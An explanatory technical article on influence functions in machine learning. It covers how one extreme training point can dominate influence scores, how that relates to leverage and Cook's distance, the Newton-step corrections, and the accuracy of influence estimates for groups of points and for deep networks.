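# Outliers in influence functions: how one extreme training point can affect a whole test set

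## What does an influence function estimate?

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its data points were given slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed the method from the late 1960s onwards, and since about 2017 machine-learning researchers have used it widely to trace a model's predictions back to its training examples. It gives each pair of training and test examples a score, which estimates how much the training example matters to the model's performance on the test example. A few extreme training points can receive very large scores, sometimes for much of a test set at once.

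A model in this setting is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector θ. A straight line has two of them and a large neural network has billions. The training set holds n points z_1, …, z_n, each with an input x_i (an image, a patient's record) and a label y_i (what the image shows, whether the patient returned to hospital). A loss function L(z, θ) gives a number for how badly the model with parameters θ fits the point z. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that make the average loss as small as possible:

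R(θ) = (1/n) [L(z_1, θ) + … + L(z_n, θ)]

The gradient of a training point, g_i, is the vector of first derivatives of that point's loss with respect to the parameters, taken at θ̂. If the gradient is long, a small change in the parameters can change that point's loss a lot. The n gradients sum to zero at θ̂, because otherwise some small change in the parameters would lower the average loss further. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures curvature. The data constrain the parameters tightly where the average loss curves steeply, but where it is nearly flat, the parameters can move a long way without raising the average loss much.

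An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate the leave-one-out effect, which is how much the parameters, a prediction or a loss would change if the model were retrained without one training point. Measuring this effect directly for all n training points takes n retrainings, which is infeasible for a large model.

### Deriving the score

Removal is all or nothing, which makes it awkward for calculus, so the derivation lets the weight of a point vary continuously. Put an extra weight ε on point i, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise

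R(θ) + ε L(z_i, θ).

Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary training. Point i has weight 1/n in R, so setting ε = -1/n cancels that weight, and the minimiser is the model that retraining without the point would produce. The true leave-one-out effect on the parameters is therefore θ(-1/n) - θ̂.

A smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum, so for every small ε

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z_i, θ(ε)) = 0.

Now differentiate this condition with respect to ε. The first term gives the Hessian of R times dθ/dε. By the product rule, the second gives the gradient of point i, plus ε times that point's own second derivatives times dθ/dε. At ε = 0 the last piece vanishes, which leaves

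H (dθ/dε) + g_i = 0, and so dθ/dε = -H^-1 g_i.

This derivative is the influence function proper. It is exact, but only as a rate of change at the moment the weight starts to move. Multiplying the rate by the step ε = -1/n gives an estimate for full removal:

parameter shift ≈ (1/n) H^-1 g_i

The approximation enters here, since the rate at ε = 0 stands in for the whole path from 0 to -1/n. The last step brings in a test point, with its own gradient g_test at θ̂. By the chain rule, a small move in the parameters changes the test loss by the dot product of g_test with that move. The influence score is therefore

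I(i, test) = (1/n) g_test^T H^-1 g_i.

The calculation can be shown with five data points, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40. The model has a single parameter θ and the loss is ½(y - θ)², so θ̂ is the mean, 10. The gradient of a point is θ̂ - y and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the point 40 is -30, so removing it should shift θ̂ by an estimated -30/5 = -6. The true shift is -7.5, since the other four numbers average 2.5. A test point with the value 3 has a gradient of 7, so the influence score of 40 on it is 7 × -6 = -42. The score correctly predicts in this example that removing 40 lowers the test loss, but it overstates the drop. The loss would really fall from 24.5 to 0.125, and it could not fall by 42 because it cannot go below zero.

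The multiplication can be done in two orders. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, compute H^-1 g_test once for each test point and then take its dot product with every training gradient. They do this without forming the Hessian, because forming and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n training points and p parameters. The other order starts with the training point's parameter shift and takes the dot product of that shift with each test gradient. Both orders give the same scores, but the second shows that all of a training point's scores come from a single parameter shift.

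### Which sign means "helpful"?

In the formula above, a positive score means that removing the training point would raise the test loss, so the point helps. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, uses the same formula and sign convention.

Papers differ in whether a positive score marks a helpful or a harmful point. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect on test loss of adding weight to a point, -g_test^T H^-1 g_i, so a positive value marks a harmful point, but they plot the negative of this in several figures. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) also counts positive as harmful. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check the sign convention first, though it doesn't affect which points have the largest absolute scores.

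Self-influence is the score of a training point on its own loss, (1/n) g_i^T H^-1 g_i.

### Assumptions and damping

The derivation differentiates the loss twice, so the loss has to be smooth. Koh and Liang tried the method on a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss has a kink. When they set the derivatives at the kink to zero, the scores considerably overestimated the true effects. When they used a smoothed version of the loss with the same trained weights, the scores were close to the effects measured by retraining.

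The parameters also have to be at a minimum, because the derivation begins by setting a gradient to zero. The Hessian has to be invertible, and it is usually assumed to be positive definite, which means that the average loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks often violate both conditions, because training stops before the parameters reach a minimum and the loss surface has directions that are flat or curve downwards.

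The standard fix for the Hessian is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number large enough to outweigh any downward curvature. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for a small image network that had not converged after 500,000 training steps. They note that damping corresponds to penalizing the squared size of the parameters.

Damping affects some directions much more than others. Along a direction with curvature μ, the inverse Hessian multiplies a gradient by 1/μ, and the damped inverse multiplies it by 1/(μ + λ). With λ = 0.01, damping reduces the shift along a direction of curvature 1 by about 1%, but it reduces the multiplier for a direction of curvature 0.0001 from 10,000 to about 99. A very large score that comes from a flat direction may therefore depend as much on the choice of λ as on the data. This is a problem because λ is hard to choose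 well. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that there may be no true answer to tune it against, and that the computation can diverge when λ is too small. Zhu and Cangelosi describe a common variant that replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation with no downward curvature, and then adds damping.

### Three senses of "outlier"

A training point can be extreme because its inputs lie far from those of the other points. It can also have a label that does not fit its inputs, which is how the lecture notes *Unusual and Influential Data* define an outlier in simple regression. Or its gradient can be much longer than the others, or point in a direction in which the others have only small components. These properties often occur together, but not always.

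Take a line through the origin, y = θx, with the loss ½(y - θx)². The gradient of a point is then (θ̂x - y)x, which is its misfit times its input. Suppose the fitted slope is 2. Suppose also that nearly all of a large training set has inputs between 0 and 5 and labels within 1 of the line, so that ordinary gradients lie between -5 and 5. Here are three of the exceptions:

| Point | Input x | Label y | Misfit (2x - y) | Gradient |
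|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 10 | -9.8 | -0.98 |
| C | 9 | 16 | 2 | 18 |

Point A has by far the most unusual input, but its gradient is zero and removing it would not change the slope. A small but nonzero error that far out would be weaker evidence that the point has little influence, because a point with high leverage pulls the line towards itself. Point B has the worst label but an ordinary gradient, because its input is near zero and so its label has little effect on the slope. Point C has the second most unusual input and the second worst label, and its gradient is by far the largest.

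In real data, the most influential point can also differ from the one that fits worst. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, examined a regression of employment on six economic variables for the years 1947 to 1962. The year with the largest misfit, relative to its standard error, was 1956. But deleting 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, changed the fitted coefficients most. An analyst who checked only the year with the largest misfit and the year with the most extreme inputs would have missed 1951.

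Classifiers behave much like the line. In logistic regression, the gradient's length is the probability the model gives to the wrong label times the length of the input. Koh and Liang conclude that "outliers can dominate the model parameters". One image in their dog-versus-fish dataset contained both animals, so neither label would have been plainly wrong. The model had 77% confidence on this image and at least 90% on every other training image. The probability factor in its gradient was therefore about 0.23, compared with 0.10 or less for the others.

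### From robust statistics to explaining predictions

Early work on the derivative had several aims, and finding outliers was only one of them. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a memorandum at Bell Laboratories, wanted to estimate the variance and bias of statistical estimates. The ordinary jackknife omits each observation in turn and recomputes the estimate. Jaeckel instead lowered the observation's weight slightly and took the limit. For an estimate that solves an equation, such as a maximum-likelihood estimate, the result is the one-parameter version of -H^-1 g_i. He credited Frank Hampel with an earlier definition of the same derivative, under the name "influence curve". Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used it to study how well an estimator withstands small departures from the assumed model. Cook studied individual points, measuring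 how far the least-squares estimate moves when one of them is removed from the data. Cook and Weisberg, in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, argued that an analyst ought to find influential cases and decide what to do with them, because a fitted model may reflect the oddities of a few cases more than the overall relationship. Cook (1986) thought that the influence curve had helped in designing robust estimators but might be "more of a hindrance than a help" in diagnostics.

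Koh and Liang used the formula to explain why a model made a particular prediction. In one case, they trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Of the 24 children in the data, they first removed 20 who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these, picked at random, each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. These rare points were the correct explanation for the error. High-influence points were also the right ones to check when Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the training labels for a spam filter. Checking emails in order of self-influence repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest training loss.

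Someone who asks why a model misread a particular photograph wants to find the training images relevant to it, but an outlier that shifts the parameters far enough can score highly even if it has little to do with that photograph. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that gradient-based estimators tend to rank the training points with the largest losses as the most influential, so all test points of a class end up with nearly the same top list. Cook wanted to find such points, but they get in the way of explaining a single prediction, even when their scores are correct.

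## Why can removing one extreme point move the parameters so far?

In least squares, the effect of removing a point has an exact formula. Let X be the matrix with one row x_i^T for each training point, made up of a 1 for the intercept and the point's inputs. The residual e_i is the point's label minus the model's prediction for it. Removing point i changes the coefficients by

θ̂_(-i) - θ̂ = -(X^T X)^-1 x_i e_i / (1 - h_i),

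where θ̂_(-i) stands for the coefficients fitted without the point, and h_i = x_i^T (X^T X)^-1 x_i is the point's leverage.

Cook obtained this from an identity for matrix inverses, but a shorter argument shows where each factor comes from. Least-squares coefficients are linear in the labels, so adding δ to y_i changes them by (X^T X)^-1 x_i δ. If we change y_i to the value predicted by the model fitted without point i, the point lies exactly on the line that best fits the others. Including it then doesn't change that line, so least squares on all n points gives θ̂_(-i). The leave-one-out residual r_i is the original y_i minus this prediction. Changing the label therefore moves it by -r_i, which moves the coefficients by -(X^T X)^-1 x_i r_i and the prediction at x_i by -h_i r_i. Therefore e_i = (1 - h_i) r_i, so dividing the ordinary residual by 1 - h_i gives the error at this point of the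 model fitted without it.

Leverage is the rate at which the prediction at a point follows the point's own label. If h_i is 0.9, raising the label by 1 raises the prediction there by 0.9. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of coefficients. They depend only on the inputs, so, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015) points out, they are the same whether the labels record economic mobility or sightings of Bigfoot. With one input and an intercept, the formula is

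h_i = 1/n + (x_i - x̄)² / Σ(x_j - x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average input, so leverage grows with the square of the distance from the average. With several inputs, a given distance counts for more in a direction where the inputs vary little.

A high-leverage point doesn't move the parameters unless it also has an error, as with point A earlier. In a small dataset from the Carnegie Mellon University notes, adding a point that was far out on both axes but on the line changed the slope only from 1.96 to 2.00.

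### Five points and one outlier

In the dataset (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (10,0), the first four points lie on the line y = x, but the least-squares line fitted to all five has slope -0.083 and intercept 1.465. The average input is 3.2 and the squared distances from it add up to 62.8, so the leverage of the last point is 1/5 + 6.8²/62.8 = 0.936. The line predicts 0.637 there, so the residual is only -0.637.

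For the last point, x_i is (1, 10), and (X^T X)^-1 x_i is (-0.1465, 0.1083), with the intercept first. The residual divided by 1 - h_i is -0.637/0.0637 = -10, which is the error of the line y = x at x = 10. Multiplying the two and changing the sign shows that removing the point changes the intercept by -1.465, to 0, and the slope by +1.083, to 1. The division by 1 - h_i accounts for most of this change, and the influence function, which leaves it out, underestimates the change by a factor of almost 16.

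| Point | Residual | Leverage | Studentised residual | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | -1.465 | 0.363 | -1.26 | 0.45 |
| (1,1) | -0.382 | 0.277 | -0.31 | 0.02 |
| (2,2) | 0.701 | 0.223 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| (3,3) | 1.783 | 0.201 | 1.37 | 0.24 |
| (10,0) | -0.637 | 0.936 | -1.73 | 22.05 |

The outlier has the second smallest residual of the five points because it has pulled the line almost all the way to itself. Anyone looking for the point that fits worst would pick (3,3), and deleting that point would leave the slope at -0.076. Teaching notes from UC San Diego also note that a high-leverage outlier can go unnoticed because its raw residual is small.

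### Cook's distance and DFFITS

A partial remedy is to divide each residual by its standard error, which is smaller at high-leverage points. This gives the studentised residual

t_i = e_i / (s √(1 - h_i)),

where s² is the sum of squared residuals divided by n - p, and p is the number of coefficients. In the example, the outlier now has the largest value, but only just. Its 1.73 is also the largest value that any point can reach with five points and two coefficients, because an outlier inflates s as well.

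Cook combined the studentised residual with leverage to measure how far the whole coefficient vector moves when a point is removed:

D_i = (t_i² / p) × h_i / (1 - h_i)

Here t_i² measures how badly the point fits, and h_i/(1 - h_i) measures how sensitive the coefficients are to a bad fit at that location. The second factor is 14.7 for the outlier and 0.25 for (3,3), which is why their Cook's distances differ so much.

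Cook's distance can be read as a confidence level. It shows which confidence region, the set of coefficient values plausible at a given level, has the new estimate on its edge after a point is removed. Cook suggested that in an uncomplicated analysis, the estimate should stay well within the region of about 10% when any one point is removed. Removing the outlier moves it to the edge of the 98% region. Removing (0,0) or (3,3) also moves it past the 10% region. Nothing is wrong with these two points, but they look influential because the outlier has pulled the fitted line away from them.

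Two points can have the same Cook's distance for very different reasons. In one of Cook's examples, one point has leverage 0.9 and a studentised residual of 1, and another has leverage 0.25 and a studentised residual of 5.2. Their distances are the same, and with 27 points and three coefficients, removing either would move the estimate to the edge of the 95% confidence region. But a test for outlying labels would flag only the second. An analyst would have to look at the inputs to see why the first matters, so Cook recommended printing the two components of the distance next to it.

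The same thing happens in real data. The Carnegie Mellon University notes regress economic mobility in American communities on the share of workers with short commutes. Eight communities appear in both the top ten for studentised residuals and the top ten for Cook's distance. The two that appear only in the Cook's distance list are Kotzebue and Bethel in Alaska, where 86% and 91% of workers have short commutes. These shares are so far above the average that the two communities move the fitted line a long way with only moderate residuals.

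DFFITS, a measure from 1980, concerns the prediction at the removed point itself. It divides the change in that prediction by its standard error, using an error estimate s_(-i) that leaves the point out:

DFFITS_i = e_i / (s_(-i) √(1 - h_i)) × √(h_i / (1 - h_i))

DFFITS leaves the point out when estimating s, so an outlier can't inflate the estimate. In the five-point example, removing the outlier changes the prediction at x = 10 from 0.637 to 10. The model then fits the other four points perfectly, so s_(-i) is zero and DFFITS is infinite. Apart from the choice of s, Cook's distance D_i is DFFITS squared and divided by p, so the two measures hold the same information.

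### Steep and flat directions

Most other smooth losses have no exact deletion formula. But the estimated shift, (1/n) H^-1 g_i, also grows for two reasons, and the eigenvectors of the Hessian separate them. These are perpendicular directions v_1, …, v_p in parameter space, each with its own curvature μ_1, …, μ_p. Splitting the gradient into its components along them gives

(1/n) H^-1 g_i = (1/n) [(v_1^T g_i / μ_1) v_1 + … + (v_p^T g_i / μ_p) v_p].

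At the trained parameters, the gradients of all n training points sum to zero. Removing point i, whose gradient is g_i, leaves the average loss of the others with a gradient of -g_i/n. The parameters then move until the curvature of the loss cancels this gradient, which takes a longer move in directions where the curvature is low. The shift can therefore be large because g_i is large or because it points in a direction of low curvature.

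Suppose there are two parameters and H = diag(10, 0.1), so the loss is steep along one axis and flat along the other. Before dividing by n, a gradient of length 1 gives a shift of 0.1 if it points along the steep axis and 10 if it points along the flat one. Even a small component along the flat axis can therefore dominate the shift. For example, the gradient (1, 0.05) points almost entirely along the steep axis, but it gives the shift (0.1, 0.5).

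*Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021) uses the curvature of the loss to explain why influence functions are sensitive to outliers. Dawid and colleagues applied influence functions to a small neural network that identifies phases of matter. In their account, the training data fix the parameters firmly along the steep directions, where the gradients of representative points lie. The gradient of an unrepresentative point may instead lie along one of the many directions with almost no curvature. Removing such a point can then change the parameters a lot, which is likely to affect many test points. To support the claim about representative points, they cite a simulated regression in which training gradients lay along the directions of highest curvature. They also cite studies of deep classifiers in which the number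 of clearly steep directions was about one less than the number of classes.

In least squares, the curvature along a direction v is the average of (v^T x_j)² over the training points, so a direction is flat when the inputs have small components along it on average. A point with a large component along a flat direction is therefore unusual. Its gradient, -e_i x_i, also has a large component in that direction unless the residual e_i is small.

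But this is only a tendency, and the five points above are a counterexample. The gradient of (10,0) is 0.637 × (1, 10), which lies within three degrees of the steepest direction. The curvature is 23.3 in that direction and 0.54 in the flattest one, so by this test the outlier looks like a representative point. However, the direction is steep mainly because of the outlier, which supplies 20.2 of the 23.2 units of curvature along its own gradient. Removing the point removes most of that curvature, and the other four points constrain the line much less. The factor 1/(1 - h_i) corrects for this, because (X^T X)^-1 x_i / (1 - h_i) is what we get if we compute the inverse without the point's own row.

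An ordinary photograph with the wrong label can also shift the parameters just because its gradient is long, even if the gradient points in a steep direction. And a gradient component along a flat direction doesn't prove that a point is strange. Dawid and colleagues note that the vast majority of a trained network's eigenvalues are close to zero, so the gradients of ordinary points may have some component along a flat direction too.

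### Which losses limit the shift?

Under squared loss, one point can move the parameters any distance. The coefficients are linear in the labels, so if a point's label is ten times as far from the line that fits the other points, removing the point moves the parameters ten times as far. Changing the last label in the example from 0 to -90 would move the fitted slope from -0.083 to -9.83. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe this with the breakdown point, the largest share of points that can be bad without moving the estimate arbitrarily far, which is zero for least squares.

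Squaring the errors gives an extreme point a large influence on the fit, as an example in the Carnegie Mellon University notes shows. Suppose a line fits 99 of 100 points perfectly and misses the last one by 11. Its average squared error is 1.21, so a line that misses every point by 1 is a better fit under least squares, with an average of 1. By absolute error, the first line is far better, with an average of 0.11 compared with 1.

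The Huber loss is a compromise between the two. It equals ½e² for residuals up to a threshold c and c|e| - ½c² beyond it. A point's gradient is then its input times its residual, with the residual capped at c in either direction, which limits the effect of a bad label. If we replace the outlier in the example with (1.5, 100), whose input is the average of the other four inputs, least squares raises the whole line by 19.7. The Huber loss with c = 1 raises it by 0.25, and would raise it by the same amount if the label were a million.

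The Huber loss caps the error factor in the gradient but not the input, so it does little about leverage. With the original outlier (10,0) and c = 2, it gives exactly the least-squares line, because no residual on that line reaches the threshold. Lowering c does not help, because as c approaches zero, the Huber fit approaches the line with the smallest total absolute error, which here runs through (1,1) and the outlier. That line misses the other three points by a total of 4.4, whereas y = x misses the outlier by 10. The logistic loss has the same weakness, since it caps the error factor at 1 but does not limit the length of the input.

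One of the two main ways statisticians have tried to deal with leverage is to give less weight to points with extreme inputs. *Exact Coordinate Descent for High-Dimensional Regularized Huber Regression* (2025), for instance, multiplies each point's inputs and label by min(1, b/‖x_i‖), so no weighted input is longer than b. *Privacy-preserving parametric inference* (2019) gives a formula for a similar estimator in which a point's influence is proportional to its capped residual times its weighted input, so with suitable weights both factors are bounded.

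Because these weights depend only on the inputs, they reduce the influence of an extreme point even when it fits the line. If the last point in the example were (10,10), it would lie on the line and be by far the most informative of the five, reducing the variance of the estimated slope by a factor of about 12.6. *Robust Linear Regression* (2014), a review, reports that weights of this kind, named after Colin Mallows, lose efficiency because they downweight such "good" leverage points. An alternative, Schweppe's estimator, reduces the effect of a residual only when the residual is large compared with the leverage, according to *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015). But the review gives both estimators a breakdown point of at most 1/(p + 1) for a model with p parameters, which is 10% for nine parameters and close to zero for a neural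 network. There is also no practical rule for choosing the best weights and threshold, according to *Exact Coordinate Descent for High-Dimensional Regularized Huber Regression*.

The other way is to use a loss that stops growing, so that a point far enough from the line has no pull on it. *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators* (2015) concludes that, among the estimators it compares, only those with such a bounded loss are robust to leverage points. Capping each squared residual at 4 fixes the five-point example, because the line y = x then has a total loss of 4, compared with 6.37 for the least-squares line. But the least-squares line is still a local minimum, since all its squared residuals are below 4, and a search that started there would stay there. A point with an extreme input can also still have a large influence if it lies close to the line, because the loss still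 counts its error and the input still multiplies it. *Highly Efficient Estimators with High Breakdown Point for Linear Models* (2022) finds that the influence of a point on such an estimator is bounded in its label but not in its inputs.

Weight decay limits the shift differently, by adding ½λ‖θ‖² to the average loss during training. This adds λ to the curvature in every direction, as damping does. With λ = 1, the two shifts calculated earlier fall from 0.1 and 10 to 0.09 and 0.91. If the original loss has no downward curvature, the length of the estimated shift is at most ‖g_i‖/(nλ). This bound grows with the length of the gradient, which has no upper limit under squared loss.

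Adding stability this way also distorts the fit. In the five-point example, a penalty on the squared slope with λ = 1 nearly halves the effect of removing the outlier, from 1.08 to 0.58. But the penalized fit without the outlier has a slope of 0.5, even though the four remaining points lie exactly on a line with slope 1.

Weight decay changes the trained model, so it changes both the true leave-one-out effect and the estimate, whereas damping shrinks only the estimate. If removing a point would move a model trained without weight decay far along a flat direction, a heavily damped score will understate that movement.

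## How accurately do influence functions estimate an outlier's effect?

Even without damping, an influence function underestimates the effect of removing an outlier. In least squares, its estimate of the change in the coefficients omits the factor 1/(1 - h_i) from the exact deletion formula, where h_i is the point's leverage. The estimate therefore equals the true change multiplied by 1 - h_i, so it is 1% too small for a point with leverage 0.01 and 90% too small for a point with leverage 0.9.

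The factor is missing because the derivation dropped ε times the point's own second derivatives, a term that vanishes at ε = 0. At full removal, this term subtracts the point's curvature from the Hessian. The influence function therefore removes the outlier's gradient but leaves its curvature in the Hessian.

In the five-point example, this puts the wrong point first:

| Point removed | Estimated change in slope | True change in slope |
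|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | -0.075 | -0.117 |
| (1,1) | -0.013 | -0.019 |
| (2,2) | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| (3,3) | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| (10,0) | 0.069 | 1.083 |

The influence function estimate of the outlier's effect is 94% too small. The outlier therefore appears to matter slightly less than (0,0), when it actually matters about nine times as much. The estimates for the three middle points are 20% to 28% too small, which makes little difference.

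Lowering the outlier's weight in stages shows where the linear estimate goes wrong. Removing a fraction t of the weight changes the slope by 0.069 × t/(1 - t h_i). Removing half the weight changes it by 0.065, and removing nine tenths changes it by 0.39. Removing the last tenth adds another 0.69, because the other points barely constrain the slope. The linear estimate uses only the rate of change at the start, so it misses this jump.

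The factor that the influence function leaves out is the same for every test prediction, because all of a training point's effects come from one parameter shift. The influence function therefore correctly estimates the relative sizes of an outlier's effects on different test predictions. Its comparisons between the outlier and other training points are wrong, and including the factor moves high-leverage points up the ranking.

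### The Newton step and the rescaled influence function

Newton's method minimises a function by replacing it with a quadratic that has the same gradient and curvature at the current position, and then jumping to the minimum of the quadratic. Suppose we apply one such step to the loss without point i, starting from θ̂. If H_i is the matrix of second derivatives of point i's own loss, the remaining loss has gradient -g_i/n and Hessian H - H_i/n, so the step is

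(1/n) (H - H_i/n)^-1 g_i.

The Newton step differs from the influence function only in that it subtracts H_i/n from the Hessian. It is exact for least squares because squared loss is quadratic. For other losses it is an approximation, because the curvature of the remaining points' loss changes as the parameters move. Daryl Pregibon noticed in 1981 that the approximation was very accurate for logistic regression.

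The Newton step takes more computation than an influence function because it needs a new inverse Hessian for each set of points to be removed, while an influence function uses the same one for every set. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, compromise by computing the Newton step for each training point separately, then adding up the steps for the points in a set to estimate the effect of removing it. For a single point, their rescaled influence function is the same as the Newton step.

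In logistic regression it takes very little extra work. The gradient of a point is a multiple of its input x_i, and its second derivatives are ŷ_i(1 - ŷ_i) x_i x_i^T, where ŷ_i is the predicted probability of the label 1. A standard identity for matrix inverses then turns the Newton step into the influence function divided by 1 - h_i, with a generalised leverage

h_i = (1/n) ŷ_i(1 - ŷ_i) x_i^T H^-1 x_i.

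Computing each leverage requires multiplying one vector by the inverse Hessian, and Rubinstein and Hopkins found the extra running time negligible in all their experiments. But the inverse Hessian is infeasible to compute for very large models.

Leverage in logistic regression depends on the fitted model, unlike leverage in least squares. The factor ŷ_i(1 - ŷ_i) peaks at 0.25, when the predicted probability is 0.5, and falls towards zero as the model becomes more confident. For Koh and Liang's image of a dog with a fish, the factor is 0.18, compared with at most 0.09 for the other training images. A point that the model misclassifies with high confidence has a large gradient but adds almost no curvature, so correcting for leverage hardly changes its influence score.

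Rubinstein and Hopkins tested both estimates on two-class logistic regression. The inputs were word counts for the Enron emails and features from pretrained networks for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Training points | Features | Features per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural or artificial sounds (ESC-50) | 1,600 | 512 | 0.32 |
| Cat or dog | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
| Truck or automobile | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
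| Dog or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.14 |
| Spam or ordinary email (Enron) | 4,137 | 3,294 | 0.80 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 40,000 | 512 | 0.01 |

On the first five datasets, they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training points and retrained. Some of the removed sets were random, and others consisted of similar points or points with high influence scores. They compared the predicted and actual changes in test predictions, test loss and the loss on the removed points. The rescaled estimates were close to the actual changes in nearly every case, with some visible error on the sound data. The ordinary influence function usually underestimated the effect. They present these results as scatter plots, without average errors.

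The last column of the table helps explain when the correction matters. Without regularisation, its value is roughly the average leverage. With all 40,000 film reviews it is about 0.01, so the correction is negligible for a typical point. When Rubinstein and Hopkins kept only some of the reviews, the influence function became less accurate, while the rescaled version mostly kept its accuracy. They also varied the regularisation on the dog and fish images. The two estimates agreed under a strong penalty but not under a weak one, because a strong penalty adds curvature that remains when a point is removed, which lowers every point's leverage.

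These averages can hide an outlier. In a large dataset with few features, most leverages are tiny, but a single point can still have a leverage near 1.

Only one of Rubinstein and Hopkins's experiments concerns single bad points. They took a random test image of a truck or an automobile, gave it the wrong label, such as "truck" for an automobile, and trained the model with it added to the training set. Then they estimated how removing the image would change the model's output for that same image, and checked the estimate by retraining without it. Across the images they tried, the influence function tended to predict too small a change, and the rescaled estimate was much closer to the actual change. Someone using influence functions to search for mislabelled images would therefore underrate those images. However, Rubinstein and Hopkins do not regard the rescaled version as a secure defence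 against deliberate data poisoning.

### Removing groups of points

Influence scores are additive, so the estimated effect of removing a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. In the five-point example, the estimates for (0,0) and (10,0) nearly cancel, so the predicted slope change from removing both is -0.006, while the true change is +1.083. Adding the two Newton steps gives +0.966, which has the right sign but is about 11% too small.

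Results on real data were much better than this example suggests. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups of training points from each of five datasets, each group containing 0.25% to 25% of the training set. They tried to make the estimates fail by choosing groups of similar points and groups whose members all had high influence on the same test point. The models were again logistic regressions, either binary or multiclass. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the predictions were often far too small. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so it can be near 1 even if every estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

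The estimates also correlated well with the actual effects for naturally occurring groups. In a language dataset where each group was one crowdworker's work, the rank correlations were between 0.77 and 0.86.

However, when removing a group lowered the test loss, the influence function did not consistently understate the drop. The score also approximates the test loss as linear in the parameters. A convex loss lies above its tangent, so this approximation overstates improvements and understates deterioration. For harmful points, the overstatement counters the underestimation caused by the missing leverage factor. This is why, for the outlier 40 in the earlier example, the influence function understated the shift in the mean but overstated the fall in the test loss.

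Koh and colleagues could not fully explain the high correlations. They proved that when a group consists of k copies of one point with leverage h, the Newton step is 1/(1 - kh) times the influence estimate. This factor is large when few other points lie in the same direction, so two nearly identical outliers can hide each other's effect. They also built artificial data in which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs.

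Rubinstein and Hopkins explain that if most points have about the same leverage, the influence function understates all their effects by about the same factor, so it still ranks them in the right order. On the cat and dog images, the factor differed depending on how the groups were chosen, and the influence function put the groups in the wrong order. The factor for an outlier also differs from the factor for the bulk of the data, so a high correlation over ordinary groups is weak evidence that an outlier is ranked correctly.

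*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) works out how the errors grow. Earlier guarantees assumed that the loss curves strongly everywhere, which is false for logistic regression, where the curvature fades as the parameters grow. The paper's theorem has two conditions that need to hold only near the Newton step. First, the curvature of the loss on the remaining points must change little along the step, so that the gradient at the end of the step is close to zero. Second, that loss must curve strongly enough around the end point that a small leftover gradient means a minimum is nearby. An outlier makes both conditions harder to meet, because the step is long and the remaining points may supply little curvature in its direction.

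They then calculate the errors for logistic regression with n points, d normally distributed features and k randomly removed points, where k and d are much smaller than √n. Up to logarithmic factors, the average errors are

Newton step: kd/n²

gap between Newton step and influence function: (k + d)√(kd)/n²

For a single point, the gap is about √d times the error of the Newton step, or ten times with 100 features. The true shift is about √d/n, so the influence function misses roughly a fraction d/n of it, which is the average leverage. But when there are many normally distributed features, all the inputs have similar lengths, so hardly any are outliers. These rates therefore describe typical points, and the error for an extreme one could be far larger.

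The same paper corrects a flaw in the rescaled influence function. Each single-point step removes only that point's curvature, even if hundreds of other points are also being removed. When k of n points are removed at random, the remaining Hessian is about (n - k)/n times the original, so Rubinstein and Hopkins multiply the sum of the steps by n/(n - k). This factor is 1.33 when a quarter of the data is removed, and practically 1 for a single point. The corrected sum was about as accurate as the full Newton step on random groups of film reviews.

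### Instability in deep networks

For neural networks, influence functions have other problems besides the missing leverage factor. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) first tested a network trained on the Iris flower measurements that was small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They chose the test point with the highest loss and removed the most influential training points one at a time, retraining from the trained weights each time. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay but only 0.51 without it, and without weight decay the estimated parameter shifts were also far from the true ones. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

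Larger networks gave mixed results. On handwritten digits (MNIST), the rank correlation for the hardest test image was 0.87 with a network of 2,600 parameters and 0.22 with ResNet-50, a standard deep image network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ResNet-50 reached 0.36 for the hardest image and 0.09 for an image with median loss. Weight decay did not always help. One network's correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.63 with it and 0.73 without it.

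Basu and colleagues found that, in the small digit network with weight decay, the estimates were much better for the 100 training points with the highest scores than for points around the 30th percentile. This is only limited evidence that the estimates are accurate for outliers. Points near the 30th percentile have very similar scores, so they are hard to rank. Basu and colleagues also picked the top points by their estimated influence, so they would have missed an outlier whose estimate was much too low.

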